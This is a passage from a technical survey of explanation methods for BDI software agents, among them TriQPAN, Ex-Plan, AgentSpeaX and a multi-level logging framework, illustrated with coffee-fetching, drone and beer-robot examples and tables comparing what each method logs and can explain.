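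If the user then asks why the agent selected that plan, the agent lists the kitchen with a rating of 30% and the office and the shop with 0% each. It gives the same answer when the user asks why it did *not* select the office plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues admit that this is obscure, but the event contains the details needed for a better answer. The rating is the product of a score for quality, a score for cost, and a 1 or 0 for whether the plan's condition holds:

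| Plan | Quality | Cost | Condition | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | bad: 0.3 | none: 1 | staff card available: 1 | 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Office | good: 0.5 | none: 1 | Ann is out: 0 | 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0 |

If Ann had been in, the office would have scored 0.5 and the agent would have chosen it. So a good answer to the original question would be that the kitchen coffee is bad but was the only coffee the agent could get.

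The paper gives no such details for the shop, only its rating of 0. Very good coffee scores 1 and a high cost scores 0.5, so the same formula would give the shop 0.5 for an agent with money. This agent presumably had none. These scores would not produce the result in Winikoff's run, where the agent has money and still prefers the kitchen.

The SARL engine uses these scores to choose, so they are not rationalisations, as annotations added to a goal-plan tree afterwards can be. The engine also records the formula, which shows which annotations affected the rating. The event includes one that the formula doesn't use, distance, which is 20 for the kitchen and 0 for the office. An explainer that translated every annotation into English would wrongly give distance as a reason.

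A listener who sees only 0% can't tell whether the agent disliked the shop, which the extraction rules would express as a valuing, or had no money for it, which they would express as a belief. Ties are also invisible. If Ann were in and the agent had money, the office and the shop would both score 0.5. The published code would then take whichever plan came first in the list, but the event would still give "highest applicability" as the criterion.

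### Questions about patterns over time

A *direct query*, such as "why this plan?", concerns one decision, goal or belief at one time. The event store also allows *temporal correlation queries*, which compare events across a whole run or many runs. For example, a user can ask whether the agent always gets coffee within ten minutes of starting work, or which places it passed through on the way. In the coffee run, the second query returns the office, then the kitchen.

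Rodriguez and colleagues had implemented most of these queries when they published the paper, but not all:

| Question | Status in SARL |
|---|---|
| Why this goal, this plan or this belief? | implemented |
| Why not this plan? Why this plan over that one? | implemented |
| Why not this goal? | partly implemented |
| Why this goal over that one? | planned |
| What sequence of values did a belief have? | implemented |
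| Does one event always, or never, follow another? | implemented |
| How many times did something happen? | mechanisms only |
| Why this outcome, or this decision outside the goal engine? | mechanisms only |

"Mechanisms only" means developers can build the query themselves from what SARL provides. Both gaps in the implementation concern the choice between goals, so a user could ask why the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop, but not why it preferred coffee to tea.

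Temporal queries can answer many questions that a goal-plan tree cannot, because the tree covers one decision at a time. But these queries mostly show *that* something happened. A user who learns that the agent does not always get coffee within ten minutes of starting work still needs a direct query about one of the exceptions to find out why.

Either kind of query can also be *continuous*: EventStoreDB keeps it running and updates the answer as events arrive. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this could support monitoring, cooperation and even a human veto. A veto would require changing the pattern, because the agent emits its `XAgentProcess` event after it has acted. A person watching the stream could stop a drone halfway to its destination, but would learn of a payment only after the agent had made it.

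### A drone without plans

The second case study is a simulated search-and-rescue drone that only reacts when it detects an object or when its battery runs low. It has no goals or plans in the BDI sense. The developer writes each reaction as a TriQPAN process, and a continuous query reports the drone's destination and the reason for it.

In the published run, the drone detects an object at (92, 73) and flies towards it, then switches to another at (25, 47). It detects two more objects but keeps its course both times because it identifies the closest object first. When the battery runs low, it turns back to base to recharge. It then detects another object but ignores it because returning to base has priority.

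The useful entries are those where the drone stays on course. A log of actions would have no entry at these moments because the drone took no new action. Here, detecting an object triggers a decision, so the log records that the drone noticed the object and why it carried on.

The reasons are fixed phrases that the developer wrote. "I identify the closest object first" appears both when the drone changes its destination and when it does not, and the answer never gives the distances that determined the choice. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a test for this problem, which is to look for two situations in which the system behaves differently but its explanation refers only to things they have in common. The paper rates the explanations of a SARL search-and-rescue system as highly reliable because they come directly from its logs. That is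 a good reason to trust the logged facts, but a weaker one to trust a phrase written in advance. Two of the three researchers also designed the pattern, and only they had used the scoresheet.

### Linking a decision to a requirement

An explanation can be accurate and still describe a bug. Suppose a programmer forgets to make having money a condition for going to the shop. An agent without money will go there and correctly explain that the shop had the highest rating, and the user will have no way of knowing that the programmer didn't intend this.

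Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025), in *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the explanation back to the system's requirements. They write these as user stories, which describe what a user wants, and system stories, which restate it from the system's side. They introduced system stories in *User and System Stories* (2021). For an agent that fetches coffee, the user story is that a researcher wants coffee in order to finish a paper's experiments. The system story adds a testable condition for each plan, for example: given that I believe a staff card is available, when I adopt the goal of getting coffee, then the kitchen plan is applicable.

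Each decision's event now contains a requirement's identifier instead of a free-text criterion. When somebody asks why the agent selected the kitchen plan, the explainer finds the event, looks up the requirement, checks in a database of verification reports that the decision complied with it, and writes the answer. The published answer gives the agent's beliefs (no money, a staff card available, Ann out) and refers the reader to the system story.

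This partly solves the problem of false criteria, because software checks the decision against a requirement outside the code. The system also monitors the agent continuously. Rodriguez and colleagues report that it detected a range of errors they had planted, although their short paper gives no numbers.

The coffee answer works partly because only one plan was available. The system story it cites specifies when each plan is applicable, but not which one to prefer. If the agent had also had money, the same story would have allowed both the kitchen and the shop, and the user would also have needed a requirement about ratings to understand the choice.

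The 2025 system also replaces EventStoreDB with OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for collecting data from running software. This lets developers see an agent's decisions next to measurements such as memory use, in tools many of them already know.

### Why is my trike late?

To use any of these queries, the user has to know what a goal or a plan is, and usually what the developer called it. *Towards Explainable BDI Agents for End-users* (Mauri and Minor, 2025) proposes a framework for people who don't know these things. Its example is a fleet of self-driving electric trikes, simulated with agents in Jadex, a Java-based BDI platform. In an earlier survey, potential passengers said they would like to ask questions such as "Why is my trike late?", but no goal or plan in the agent corresponds to lateness.

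The framework has four layers. The user picks a question from a list in everyday language. For each question, a developer has prepared several candidate answers, each with a test. The framework runs the tests on the recorded TriQPAN events, and a large language model then phrases the answers whose tests pass.

For the late trike, one candidate is that another customer's trip overran. Mauri and Minor give the test in pseudocode:

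1. Search backwards from the newest event for the moment when the agent committed to this customer's trip.
2. Continue backwards to the previous commitment to a customer, and take that trip as the predecessor.
3. Find the most recent end time recorded for the predecessor. The agent may have revised it several times.
4. If the predecessor ends after this customer's trip should start, accept the answer.

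This works if the trikes serve customers in the order they accept them. If people could book ahead, the previous commitment might be for a trip much later in the day, and the test would attribute the delay to a trip that had not begun. The framework can also find only causes that a developer has thought of. The simulation doesn't yet include traffic jams, so every delay comes from the agent's own schedule. On a real street, the framework would need many more candidate causes.

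Most of the other questions are easier to answer. "When will you arrive?" needs only the latest value of one belief. "Why is this trike responsible for me?" has three possible answers, one of which is that another trike passed the job on after a negotiation. The test for each answer checks whether the matching event exists for that trip.

Mauri and Minor present this as a feasibility check. They had not yet built the full implementation, run a user study, or settled what the framework should report when several causes pass their tests.

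The trike agents are also a test of explainability by design, because their developers had not planned for explanations. Mauri and Minor had to find the important decision points in the existing code and place a logging call at each possible outcome. Their method is close to that of Harbers and colleagues but has a better format for the log entries. Yan and colleagues call this approach explicit logging and prefer implicit logging, in which the platform produces a uniform trace without work from the programmer.

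### What the pattern costs

TriQPAN provides implicit logging only if the agent's interpreter is built from the pattern. According to the entry for *TriQPAN (Trigger, Query, Process, Action, Notification)* in Explainable Agent Patterns (XAG), a developer needs an event database, a language that supports both events and goals, a connector between the two, and code that represents all information as beliefs and makes every change of state through an event. A developer starting a new project in SARL can meet these conditions fairly easily, but one with a working Jason agent would have to rewrite the interpreter, move the agent to another language or place logging calls by hand.

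Rodriguez and Thangarajah ask the developers of other agent languages to do this work once for all their users. Beaumont, Yan and Collier take a step in that direction in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, which describes a prototype for the language ASTRA. In the prototype, the agent's reasoning cycle adds to an explanation store as it runs.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that developers get explanations with little or no overhead. This is plausible for decisions that the goal engine makes, since it records them automatically, but less convincing for everything else. In the published code for the drone's low-battery reaction, one of the six statements changes the destination, and the other five create, fill and send the event.

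The evidence is also limited to two case studies, the coffee example and part of a search-and-rescue application, both built by the team that designed the pattern. They show that the pattern works, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not measure how long developers take to learn it, how much it slows an agent down or how large the event store becomes, and they did not test the explanations on users. Rodriguez and Thangarajah expect long-running systems to produce very large numbers of events, and they list the need for better query languages among the problems still to solve. Another of these problems is that stored values can be ambiguous. For example, an event may record that the temperature was `HIGH` without recording what counts as high.

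The English is basic, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Answers contain names straight from the code, such as `GetKitchenCoffee`, and Rodriguez and colleagues plan to adopt the algorithms of Winikoff and colleagues for better sentences. These algorithms would also help with a more serious gap, the lack of a formal definition of an explanation. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff and colleagues object that work of this kind offers no such definition and treats the extraction of explanations as an engineering matter. TriQPAN's rules specify what a decision must record, but not which parts of the record belong in an answer. The event for the coffee choice contains beliefs, scores, distances and a formula for each plan, and whoever writes the query has to decide which of them the user will see.

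## Explanations built from the logs of AgentSpeak programs

Few developers of existing BDI agents planned for explanations, and rebuilding a working agent around a pattern such as TriQPAN takes a lot of effort. It is easier to leave the agent's program unchanged, have its interpreter log what happens, and build explanations from the log afterwards. For Jason, Yan and colleagues and Winikoff and colleagues both describe loggers that extend two of the interpreter's Java classes, one for the agent's reasoning and one for its contact with the outside world. The programmer only has to select the extended classes, but choosing what to take from the log is harder.

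### From debugging to a "why" button

This approach began as a way to find bugs. A programmer usually notices a defect because the program does something unexpected, and *Debugging is explaining* (Hindriks, 2012) pointed out that finding the cause means explaining that behaviour. Ko and Myers had already built the Whyline, a tool that lets programmers ask why a program did or didn't produce some output, and found that it made debugging much faster. *Debugging agent programs with "why?" Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) adapted the idea to AgentSpeak and formally defined the questions and their answers.

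In both adaptations, each event in the log has a local explanation that refers to earlier events. For example, an agent performed an action because its preconditions held and the agent had selected a plan containing the action. The programmer can then ask why the agent selected that plan, and so on back to the start of the run.

Logging enough information to explain an agent's behaviour can slow the program down, and an agent that reacts late may perceive different things and act differently. Koeman (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, reduced the slowdown by recording only the changes to the agent's beliefs and goals. A debugger can reconstruct the agent's state at any past moment from these changes. The same tests passed and failed with recording on as with it off.

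Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, used this recording method to produce explanations for robot users. They worked with Gwendolen, a BDI language similar to AgentSpeak, and added events for the selection of plans and the handling of intentions. They also numbered each intention, because an agent with several intentions switches between them, and the plan it selected most recently may be unrelated to the action being explained. Winikoff's 2017 definitions avoided this problem by assuming that the agent finishes one plan before it does anything else.

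For the coffee agent, the answer to "why did you get your own card?" would be roughly, "I selected a plan that contained this action, because I believed I had my own card and had added the goal of getting a staff card." The explanation stops there by default, but the user can click on the belief or the goal to ask about it. A developer makes the explanations readable by writing a *predicate dictionary*, which pairs each symbol in the program with an English phrase.

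Winikoff's answers include the fact that the earlier steps of the plan had succeeded. Koeman and colleagues left this out because they thought end users would not count it as part of an explanation. They also left out why-not questions. They evaluated their explanations informally by showing samples to the developers of a drone that inspects oil rigs, who thought their users would find the explanations helpful. Those users are experts in drones and offshore inspection, so this is little evidence that the explanations would help the general public.

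### One log, three levels

Yan and colleagues observe that people ask about the same run for different reasons. A developer may be looking for a bug, a designer may want to check that the agent reasons as intended, and the owner of a household robot may want to know why there is no beer. Their framework therefore has three levels. The *implementation level* uses the terms of Jason, the *design level* uses beliefs, goals and intentions, and the *domain level* uses the terms of the application.

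At each level, the explainer presents the run as a *narrative*, a sequence of events written as sentences. The explanation of an event consists of the earlier events in the narrative that caused it. To set up a level, somebody has to specify its types of event and an explanation function, which links each event to its causes. The upper two levels also need a mapping function, which builds their events from patterns in the level below. These are some of the mappings from Jason to BDI terms:

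| Jason events, in this order | BDI event |
|---|---|
| new percept, belief added | new belief |
| plan selected, intention created | new intention |
| intention created, external action triggered, action finished | action executed |
| intention removed because its plan finished, goal removed as achieved | goal achieved |
| goal removed, plan for handling the failure selected | goal dropped |

Other events may come between those in a pattern. Technical entries that match no pattern, such as the start of each reasoning cycle and internal actions like joining two pieces of text, are left out.

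The main example is a robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because the owner has reached the daily limit of ten. This episode takes twelve entries at the implementation level and about four at the design level, where the robot adopts the goal that its owner has a beer, finds no applicable plan, creates an intention to deal with the failure, and sends an apology.

At the implementation level, the explanation functions identify the cause of an event as the most recent creation of a goal within the same intention. For example, the robot took a beer out of the fridge because it had the goal that its owner has a beer. At the design level, an intention explains an action, and a goal explains the intention. When a goal fails, a failed intention explains the failure, and a failed action explains why the intention failed.

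Neither function includes context conditions or rejected plans. The design-level answer to why the coffee agent fetched its card would be that it had an intention to get a staff card, using the plan for its own card. This adds little to the "parent goal" pattern of Broekens and colleagues. The implementation-level narrative does list the plan options with their conditions, but readers have to find the relevant entry themselves.

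The two functions also conflict with the framework's rule that explanations at different levels must agree. If one BDI event explains another, the Jason events behind the first should explain those behind the second. At the design level, an intention explains an action, and the intention comes partly from the selection of a plan. The implementation-level explanation should therefore include the plan selection, but the function there returns only the creation of the goal. Yan and colleagues present that function as a basic example, and plan selection would be easy to add.

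### What the prototype can do

The prototype covers the implementation and design levels. After a run, the user uploads the log files to a web page, chooses an agent and a level, reads the narrative and clicks an event to see its explanation.

Yan and colleagues tried the narrative explanations on two bugs they had planted in the beer robot. In the first, the robot doesn't open the fridge before it reaches for a beer. Jason's console prints a long error message that doesn't make the cause clear, whereas the narrative shows that the robot dropped its goal because the action of getting a beer failed. The narrative can't show that the fridge was shut, because the log covers only the agent.

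The second bug produces no error message. When the supermarket delivers new beer, the robot doesn't update its belief about what is in the fridge, so it orders again. The console shows only the repeated deliveries, but the narrative shows the robot choosing a plan whose condition is that no beer is available, which points directly to the missing update. The narrative is useful here, although the developer still has to recognise the important line.

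The design level works less well for the refused beer. When asked about the apology, the prototype's answer is that the robot sent it because of intention 62, for the goal that its owner has a beer, using a plan called `p__3`. The answer doesn't mention the daily limit, so a designer would have to look up the plan in the code to find it.

The domain level is supposed to solve this. Its events come from use cases, which describe how the system should respond to its users. For the refused beer, the explanation would be that the request went over the daily limit. However, Yan and colleagues only sketch this level. They list eight domain events for the robot but give mappings for only two, and neither is the failed check of the daily limit. The prototype therefore has no explanations for the end users at the top of the framework. It also doesn't accept why-not questions, and nobody has tested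 it with users.

Yan, Burattini and colleagues presented the first version of the framework in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (2023). Its design-level narrative was in the first person, so the agent reported having committed to a desire or given one up. They thought this would make the narrative more vivid. The 2025 version uses impersonal sentences.

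### Beyond the single agent

A log of one agent's reasoning can't show why an action failed in the outside world or how several agents affected each other. *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the environment, to organisations of agents and to the interactions between all of these. In its example, Giacomo wants to build a house, and his agent hires companies through electronic auctions, then coordinates them as an organisation with roles, goals and norms.

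Each auction is an *artifact*, an object in the environment that agents can use but that makes no decisions itself. The extended framework logs every operation on an artifact, so it can connect an agent's decision to bid with the bid that the auction received. A log of the fridge in the earlier example could show that somebody had tried to take a beer while the door was shut.

The domain-level questions are those a client would ask, such as why the house was late. The system should answer that laying the floors took longer than expected. If the client asks why company A didn't win the contract for the floors, it should answer that the company charged more. These are examples of intended output, since the implementation is still in progress.

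The explanation function that the paper suggests for the design level would not produce such answers. It links each event to the first event in the life of the same object, so it would explain a company's attention to an auction by the auction's creation, which is a necessary condition but hardly a reason. The paper presents this function as one of several possibilities. Another difficulty is that an explainer must put events in the right order when the logs come from different machines.

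In a 2026 summary of their work, Yan and colleagues also suggest applying the framework to agents that use large language models. The design level would describe these agents in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. Each of these corresponds to an entry in a Jason agent's log, but with a language model, somebody would first have to show that the beliefs and goals in the narrative match what produced the behaviour.

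### Ex-Plan: the event that ruled out the alternative

Davies and Esfandiari designed *Ex-Plan* for contrastive questions only. The user picks an event from the log and names an action as the foil. Ex-Plan then takes four steps:

1. *Find the real plan*, the one that produced the event. If the log doesn't link them directly, Ex-Plan searches backwards for the last plan selection in the same intention.
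2. *Find the foil plan.* It searches the plan library for plans whose body contains the foil. If there are several, it takes the one whose preconditions are most similar to those of the real plan.
3. *Subtract the preconditions* of the real plan from those of the foil plan. A plan's preconditions here are its trigger and its context condition.
4. *Find the divergence points.* For each remaining condition, it searches for the last event, before the agent selected the real plan, that left the condition false.

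The running example is the household robot that ordered five beers online. The user asks why it did so instead of getting one from the fridge. These are the preconditions of the two plans:

| Precondition | Real plan: order beer | Foil plan: get beer |
|---|---|---|
| goal: the owner has a beer | yes | yes |
| the robot is at the fridge | yes | yes |
| no beer is available in the fridge | yes | |
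| beer is available in the fridge | | yes |
| the robot isn't already holding a beer | | yes |

Only one plan contains the action of getting a beer, so step 2 is easy here. Suppose there were also a plan for tidying the fridge that involves taking out the beer and requires only that the robot is at the fridge. One similarity measure Davies and Esfandiari suggest divides the number of shared preconditions by the number of distinct preconditions across the two plans. The plan for getting a beer shares two of five preconditions with the real plan, which gives 0.4. The tidying plan shares one of four, which gives 0.25, so Ex-Plan would correctly ignore it.

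Subtracting the real plan's preconditions leaves the last two rows of the table. Davies and Esfandiari report only the availability of beer, but by their definition the condition about holding a beer also remains. The answer is the same either way. The robot had never held a beer, so no event in the log made that condition false. For the other condition, the search finds when the robot removed its belief that beer was available. Ex-Plan returns a short trail in which the robot stops believing there is beer in the fridge, selects the plan for ordering beer, and orders it.

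This is a very good answer for somebody with access to the log. It gives the one relevant belief and when it changed, so they can go straight to the evidence.

### The crowded dining room and the left turn

In the second scenario, a cleaning robot normally cleans the rooms of a house in order but skips the dining room because it is crowded. The user asks why it cleaned the kitchen instead. The foil plan requires that the dining room is next and does not have heavy foot traffic. Ex-Plan finds one event for each condition. The robot removed the belief that the dining room was next and added the belief that the room was crowded.

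The second event caused the first, but the basic answer lists them separately. If the log contains enough links between events, Ex-Plan can connect the two by extending each trail back to the plan that changed the belief and to whatever triggered that plan.

The third scenario needs this extension more. A self-driving car usually turns right at a certain junction but turns left after a warning about traffic. The reported answer is that the car removed its belief that right was the chosen route. This almost repeats the question, because the passenger wants to hear about the traffic, which is one step earlier in the chain of causes.

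Davies and Esfandiari adapted the beer robot from an example that comes with Jason. They ran all three scenarios on MicroASL, a small AgentSpeak interpreter, because feeding scripted percepts into Jason takes more work. They argue that Ex-Plan would work with any interpreter that produces a suitable log. This seems right, since Ex-Plan relies only on features that all AgentSpeak languages share. Ex-Plan's running time depends mainly on the length of the log, because each missing condition may require a search through the whole log.

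In each scenario, the foil plan was unavailable because a belief had changed during the run. Ex-Plan gives no explanation when the foil plan was also available, as with the shop plan in the coffee run. It also gives none if the missing condition was never true. Suppose somebody asks the coffee agent why it went to the kitchen instead of Ann's office, where the missing condition is that Ann is in. If the agent never believed this, no event made it false, so the search finds nothing. An explainer could report that the agent had never believed Ann was in, but the published definition doesn't provide for this.

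Comparing two plans can also go wrong if they serve different goals. If the user asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to Ann's office, Ex-Plan compares the plan for getting a card with the plan for getting office coffee. The subtraction then leaves the goal of getting coffee as a possibly missing condition, even though the agent had this goal all along. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that their method assumes the two plans are local alternatives.

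### AgentSpeaX: factors with a time

In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff and colleagues keep the beliefs, desires and valuings of the tree-based method, but take them from plan instances instead of a goal-plan tree. A plan instance is a plan with its variables filled in, which the trace records at the time the agent selected it. Every factor therefore has a time:

```
D:(G, t)         the agent was pursuing goal G
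B:(C, t)         the agent believed condition C
V:(P1 < P2, t)   the agent preferred plan P2 to plan P1
```

For the coffee agent's trip to fetch its card, these rules give seven factors instead of the original six. Two are desires, now taken from the goals that triggered the plans. The agent wanted coffee at turn 1 and a staff card at turn 2. The other five factors are the same as before but now include times, so they stay correct if Ann comes back later.

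Winikoff and colleagues also define more exactly which preconditions to leave out. They call what remains the *residual*. If C is the precondition of an action and S is the set of facts that earlier steps established, the residual C′ must satisfy

```
S ∧ C′ ⊨ C
```

which means that the earlier facts and the residual together guarantee the precondition. For making coffee in the kitchen, nothing remains, because earlier steps provided the card and took the agent there.

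The published algorithm can produce a false explanation when a precondition has alternatives. Suppose the coffee machine accepts either a card or coins, and an agent without coins has fetched its card. The precondition already holds, so the algorithm should return nothing. Instead, it processes the two alternatives separately, removes the card from the first, ignores the empty result, and returns the second. The explanation would then include a belief that the agent did not hold, namely that it had coins. The formula above still holds, because coins would be enough, but the rule adds the residual as a belief without checking that the agent held it. Returning nothing as soon as earlier steps have fully established one alternative fixes the problem.

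### Adapting the rules to Jason

Real Jason programs contain several things that the general rules don't cover, so Winikoff and colleagues make three changes.

They allow negated conditions, and they separate the facts that a step makes true from those it makes false.

They also treat every step in a plan as an action. Checking a belief becomes an action with that belief as its precondition, and adding or deleting a belief becomes an action with the change as its postcondition. Many of the effects are therefore available without extra work from the programmer, who still has to describe the effects of actions in the outside world.

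The explainer treats every choice between plans as an *sone* node, so it considers only the rejected plans that come earlier in the program than the chosen one. It reports a valuing only if someone has supplied preference information.

Each step must also belong to only one plan instance. If two plans both contain `goto(kitchen)`, someone has to give the two steps different names. The explainer doesn't yet cover plans that start when a belief changes, which is a serious gap because many agents mostly react to events. For example, the beer robot's whole run starts with such a plan, which reacts to its owner's request.

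### The cleaning robot in Prolog

The explainer is a Prolog program that follows the rules closely. Winikoff and colleagues tested it on a robot that checks one location after another for garbage. When a location is clean, the robot moves to the next one and adopts the goal of checking again. Such a plan makes a goal-plan tree endless.

In the example, the first location is clean and the robot picks up garbage at the second. When asked why it did so, the explainer produces these factors, translated here into English:

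| Time | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | check the locations | there is no garbage here |
| 2 | deal with the garbage, take it, make sure of picking it up, carry it to the bin | there is garbage here; the condition "there is no garbage here" is false |

The robot believed at one time that there was garbage and at another that there wasn't, so the explanation would contain a contradiction if it left out the times. Including them makes the explanation accurate and shows how the robot got from one situation to the other.

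The explanation is also long. The two beliefs at time 2 are equivalent, and the checks at time 1 explain little about the garbage at time 2. Under the same rules, the explanation for a robot that had passed fifty clean locations would list fifty earlier desires and fifty earlier beliefs before mentioning the garbage. A developer might want them all, but a user would need the explainer to combine them into something like "I had been checking the locations one by one".

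Winikoff and colleagues translated the Jason run into Prolog by hand. They had a logger that recorded the necessary information, but had not finished the program to convert its output. The example therefore tests the rules, but does not yet test the whole process of producing an explanation from a running agent.

### Agents that ask each other why

*AgentSpeaX* also lets one agent ask another for an explanation. It adds two message types to KQML, an established language for messages between agents.

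An `AskWhy` message contains an action, the time it happened and, optionally, a foil. The asking agent suspends the intention that sent the message until it gets a reply. The other agent passes the question to its explainer, which has been collecting that agent's beliefs, goals and actions during the run. The agent then sends the resulting factors back in a `TellWhy` message, and the first agent stores them and resumes its intention. An agent can also send a `TellWhy` message without being asked, in which case the recipient just stores it.

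Because the reply is data, the recipient can reason about it without parsing English. For example, if the coffee agent's reply includes the belief that Ann is out, an agent that schedules meetings could check this against her calendar. Winikoff and colleagues let the developer decide what the recipient does with an explanation.

The time in the question is a practical problem because it refers to a step in the other agent's trace, and an outside agent has no obvious way of knowing that getting the card was step 2. The two agents would need a shared clock, or the agent receiving the question would have to find the most recent matching action itself.

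The asking agent also can't tell why a reply is empty. The explainer returns an empty set of factors if the action did not happen at that time, but a contrastive explanation could also be empty if no factor separates the action from the foil.

Yan presents a broader plan for explanations between agents, which Beaumont and colleagues developed in 2025. It covers how agents request explanations, collect and store the material, turn it into an answer, and communicate the result. The `AskWhy` message handles the request. The plan calls for communicating the result in a uniform format that any agent can understand. The factors in a `TellWhy` message only partly meet this requirement, because they contain symbols from the sender's program. An agent that has never come across `staffCardAvailable` can store the belief but can't do much with it.

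### Three answers about the same beer

The differences between the three methods are easiest to see when each is used to explain why the robot ordered beer instead of getting some from the fridge.

| Method | Form of the answer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-level framework | part of a narrative | The robot ordered beer because of an intention to achieve the goal that its owner has a beer. |
| Ex-Plan | an event and what followed | The robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge, so it selected the plan for ordering and ordered. |
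| AgentSpeaX | a set of factors | When it chose the plan, the robot believed that no beer was available in the fridge. |

The narrative doesn't really answer the question, because the framework can't take the foil into account. It is more useful to somebody who doesn't yet know what to ask. A developer reading through the run may notice that the robot ordered twice and only then wonder why.

Ex-Plan and AgentSpeaX identify the same belief. Davies and Esfandiari make a similar comparison with Winikoff's earlier contrastive method, which starts with four factors for this question and narrows them to the one about the empty fridge. That factor is probably enough for the robot's owner, but someone who suspects a faulty sensor needs the event, because it shows when the belief changed and where to look next.

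AgentSpeaX can explain more kinds of choice. It checks whether a condition held at the time, so it can report that Ann was out even if the agent never believed she was in. In Jason, it reports this only if the office plan comes before the kitchen plan in the program. It can also report a preference between two available plans, if somebody has recorded that preference.

The two methods would work well together, since both need a time-ordered log of beliefs and plan selections. An explainer could use AgentSpeaX's rules to find the belief that determined which plan the agent selected, then use Ex-Plan's backward search to find the event that produced that belief.

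## What the agent's interpreter must record

Every method needs both the log and the program to explain a run. The methods differ in how much of each they need and in how much of the interpreter has to change to provide it.

| Approach | Log of the run | Knowledge in advance | Change to the interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-plan tree | actions, and which conditions held at each choice | the tree with its node types, preconditions and postconditions; optional scores for quality, cost and distance | some, to save the conditions at each choice |
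| Dialogue | percepts, beliefs, selected plan and action at every time step | plan library with priorities | none for SimpleBDI; other languages need a translator |
| Argumentation | beliefs and messages that serve as premises, and the arguments themselves if they drive decisions | schemes and sentence templates | none for arguments built afterwards; otherwise a new decision procedure |
| TriQPAN | every change of state, and one event per decision with its trigger, query results, criterion and actions | plan ratings and their formula | a new interpreter, or logging calls placed by hand |
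| Multi-level framework | percepts, messages, and events for beliefs, plans, goals, intentions and actions | mappings between levels, and an explanation function for each level | two extended classes in Jason |
| Ex-Plan | changes to beliefs and goals, plan selections, actions, and plans as the agent loads them | nothing beyond the log | none if the interpreter already logs these events |
| AgentSpeaX | beliefs, plan instances and executed steps, all with times | plan library, any known preconditions and postconditions, preferences | two extended classes in Jason |

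The tree method has one of the shortest logs but needs the most preparation. TriQPAN's log contains nearly everything, but somebody has to rebuild the interpreter to produce it.

All of these methods need a record of more than the agent's actions. *The Secret Life of Traces*, by Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, compares how different fields use traces. Checking a run against a specification requires only the events in the right order, but explaining the run also requires the state in which each event happened. For example, a trace that explains why an agent went to a restaurant has to show that the agent was hungry or that its fridge was empty. The paper therefore defines a trace as a sequence of pairs, each made up of a state and whatever changed it, and treats the plan library as a second input.

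The log has to contain the actual changes to the agent's beliefs and goals, and only the interpreter can supply them. Logging commands added to the agent's program would miss some changes, as Koeman explains, because not all changes originate there. In the language GOAL, for example, the interpreter deletes a goal once the agent has achieved it. Some commands also change nothing, such as adding a belief that the agent already holds. Winikoff and colleagues point out that deletions in Jason often contain a variable. If the coffee agent deletes whatever it believes about Ann's whereabouts, the command doesn't show which belief was deleted.

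### Why not Ann's office, and why not the shop?

On the coffee run, the agent did not choose Ann's office or the shop, for different reasons. Ann's office was blocked because Ann was out. The shop was available because the agent had money, but the agent preferred the kitchen.

No published study compares the methods on these questions, so the answers below come from applying each published definition by hand. The table gives only the part of each answer that concerns the foil. With TriQPAN's published scores, an agent with money would go to the shop, so the table uses a score of 0.2 for a high cost instead of 0.5.

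| Approach | Why not Ann's office? | Why not the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-plan tree | I believed Ann was out. | I prefer the kitchen to the shop. |
| Dialogue | I had not perceived that Ann was in. | The kitchen plan ranks at least as high as the shop plan. |
| Argumentation | Ann was out, because the receptionist said so and receptionists know who is in. | No answer if the preference is only a ranking. |
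| TriQPAN | The office scored 0, because Ann was out. | The kitchen scored 0.3 and the shop 0.2, because the shop is expensive. |
| Multi-level framework | No answer. | No answer. |
| Ex-Plan | The moment when the agent stopped believing that Ann was in, if there was one. | No answer. |
| AgentSpeaX | I believed Ann was out at turn 1, if the office plan comes before the kitchen plan in the program. | I preferred the kitchen at turn 1, if somebody has recorded this preference. |

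An explainer can answer the question about the office from a log of belief changes. It starts from the agent's initial beliefs, applies every logged change up to the moment when the agent chose the kitchen plan, and checks the office plan's context condition against the result. If the result doesn't include the belief that Ann is in, the condition was false, whether the agent had lost that belief or never had it. Ex-Plan's log therefore contains enough for an answer even when the agent never had the belief and Ex-Plan's search for an event finds nothing. In the dialogue, by convention, an agent that lacked a belief from the start may answer as though a percept at time 0 had removed it.

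The same procedure can't explain why the agent didn't choose the shop. The belief log shows only that the agent had money, so the shop plan's condition was true. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this limit. They write that to explain a choice between two applicable plans, the interpreter would also have to record why it selected one, for instance because of plan order, a priority or a tie-breaking rule. The logger that Koeman and colleagues built for Gwendolen records the set of applicable plans and the plan selected from it, so the coffee agent's log would show that the kitchen and the shop were both available and that the agent chose the kitchen, but not why.

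Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* describes two ways to answer questions about something a system did not do. A recorder can store the alternatives when the system makes the choice, or an explainer can later return to the component that made the choice and explore what else it might have done. The second way works well for a Jason agent that chooses by program order, because its beliefs and plan library are enough to reconstruct every choice between plans without recording each one. The true answer about the shop would then be "the kitchen plan was the first one in my program that I could use", which none of the published definitions produces.

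The answers about the shop also differ in depth, though less than the terminology suggests. A priority of 3 against 2 and a preference for the kitchen both show only that the agent ranks one plan above the other. Winikoff and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a preference comes from plan order, a priority set by the designer or a calculation, and a valuing looks the same in all three cases. The rating formula also shows that cost put the shop behind. The scores that Winikoff and colleagues attached to the goal-plan tree in 2021 can do the same if the agent uses them to choose.

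Even the formula relies on a number that the developer chose. If the listener asks why a high cost scores only 0.2, no trace of the agent will contain the developer's reason.

### Beliefs that no event added

An agent can hold a belief that never appears in its log. In Jason, a developer could define the condition for the kitchen plan with two rules:

```
staffCardAvailable :- ownCard.
staffCardAvailable :- colleagueCard.
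```

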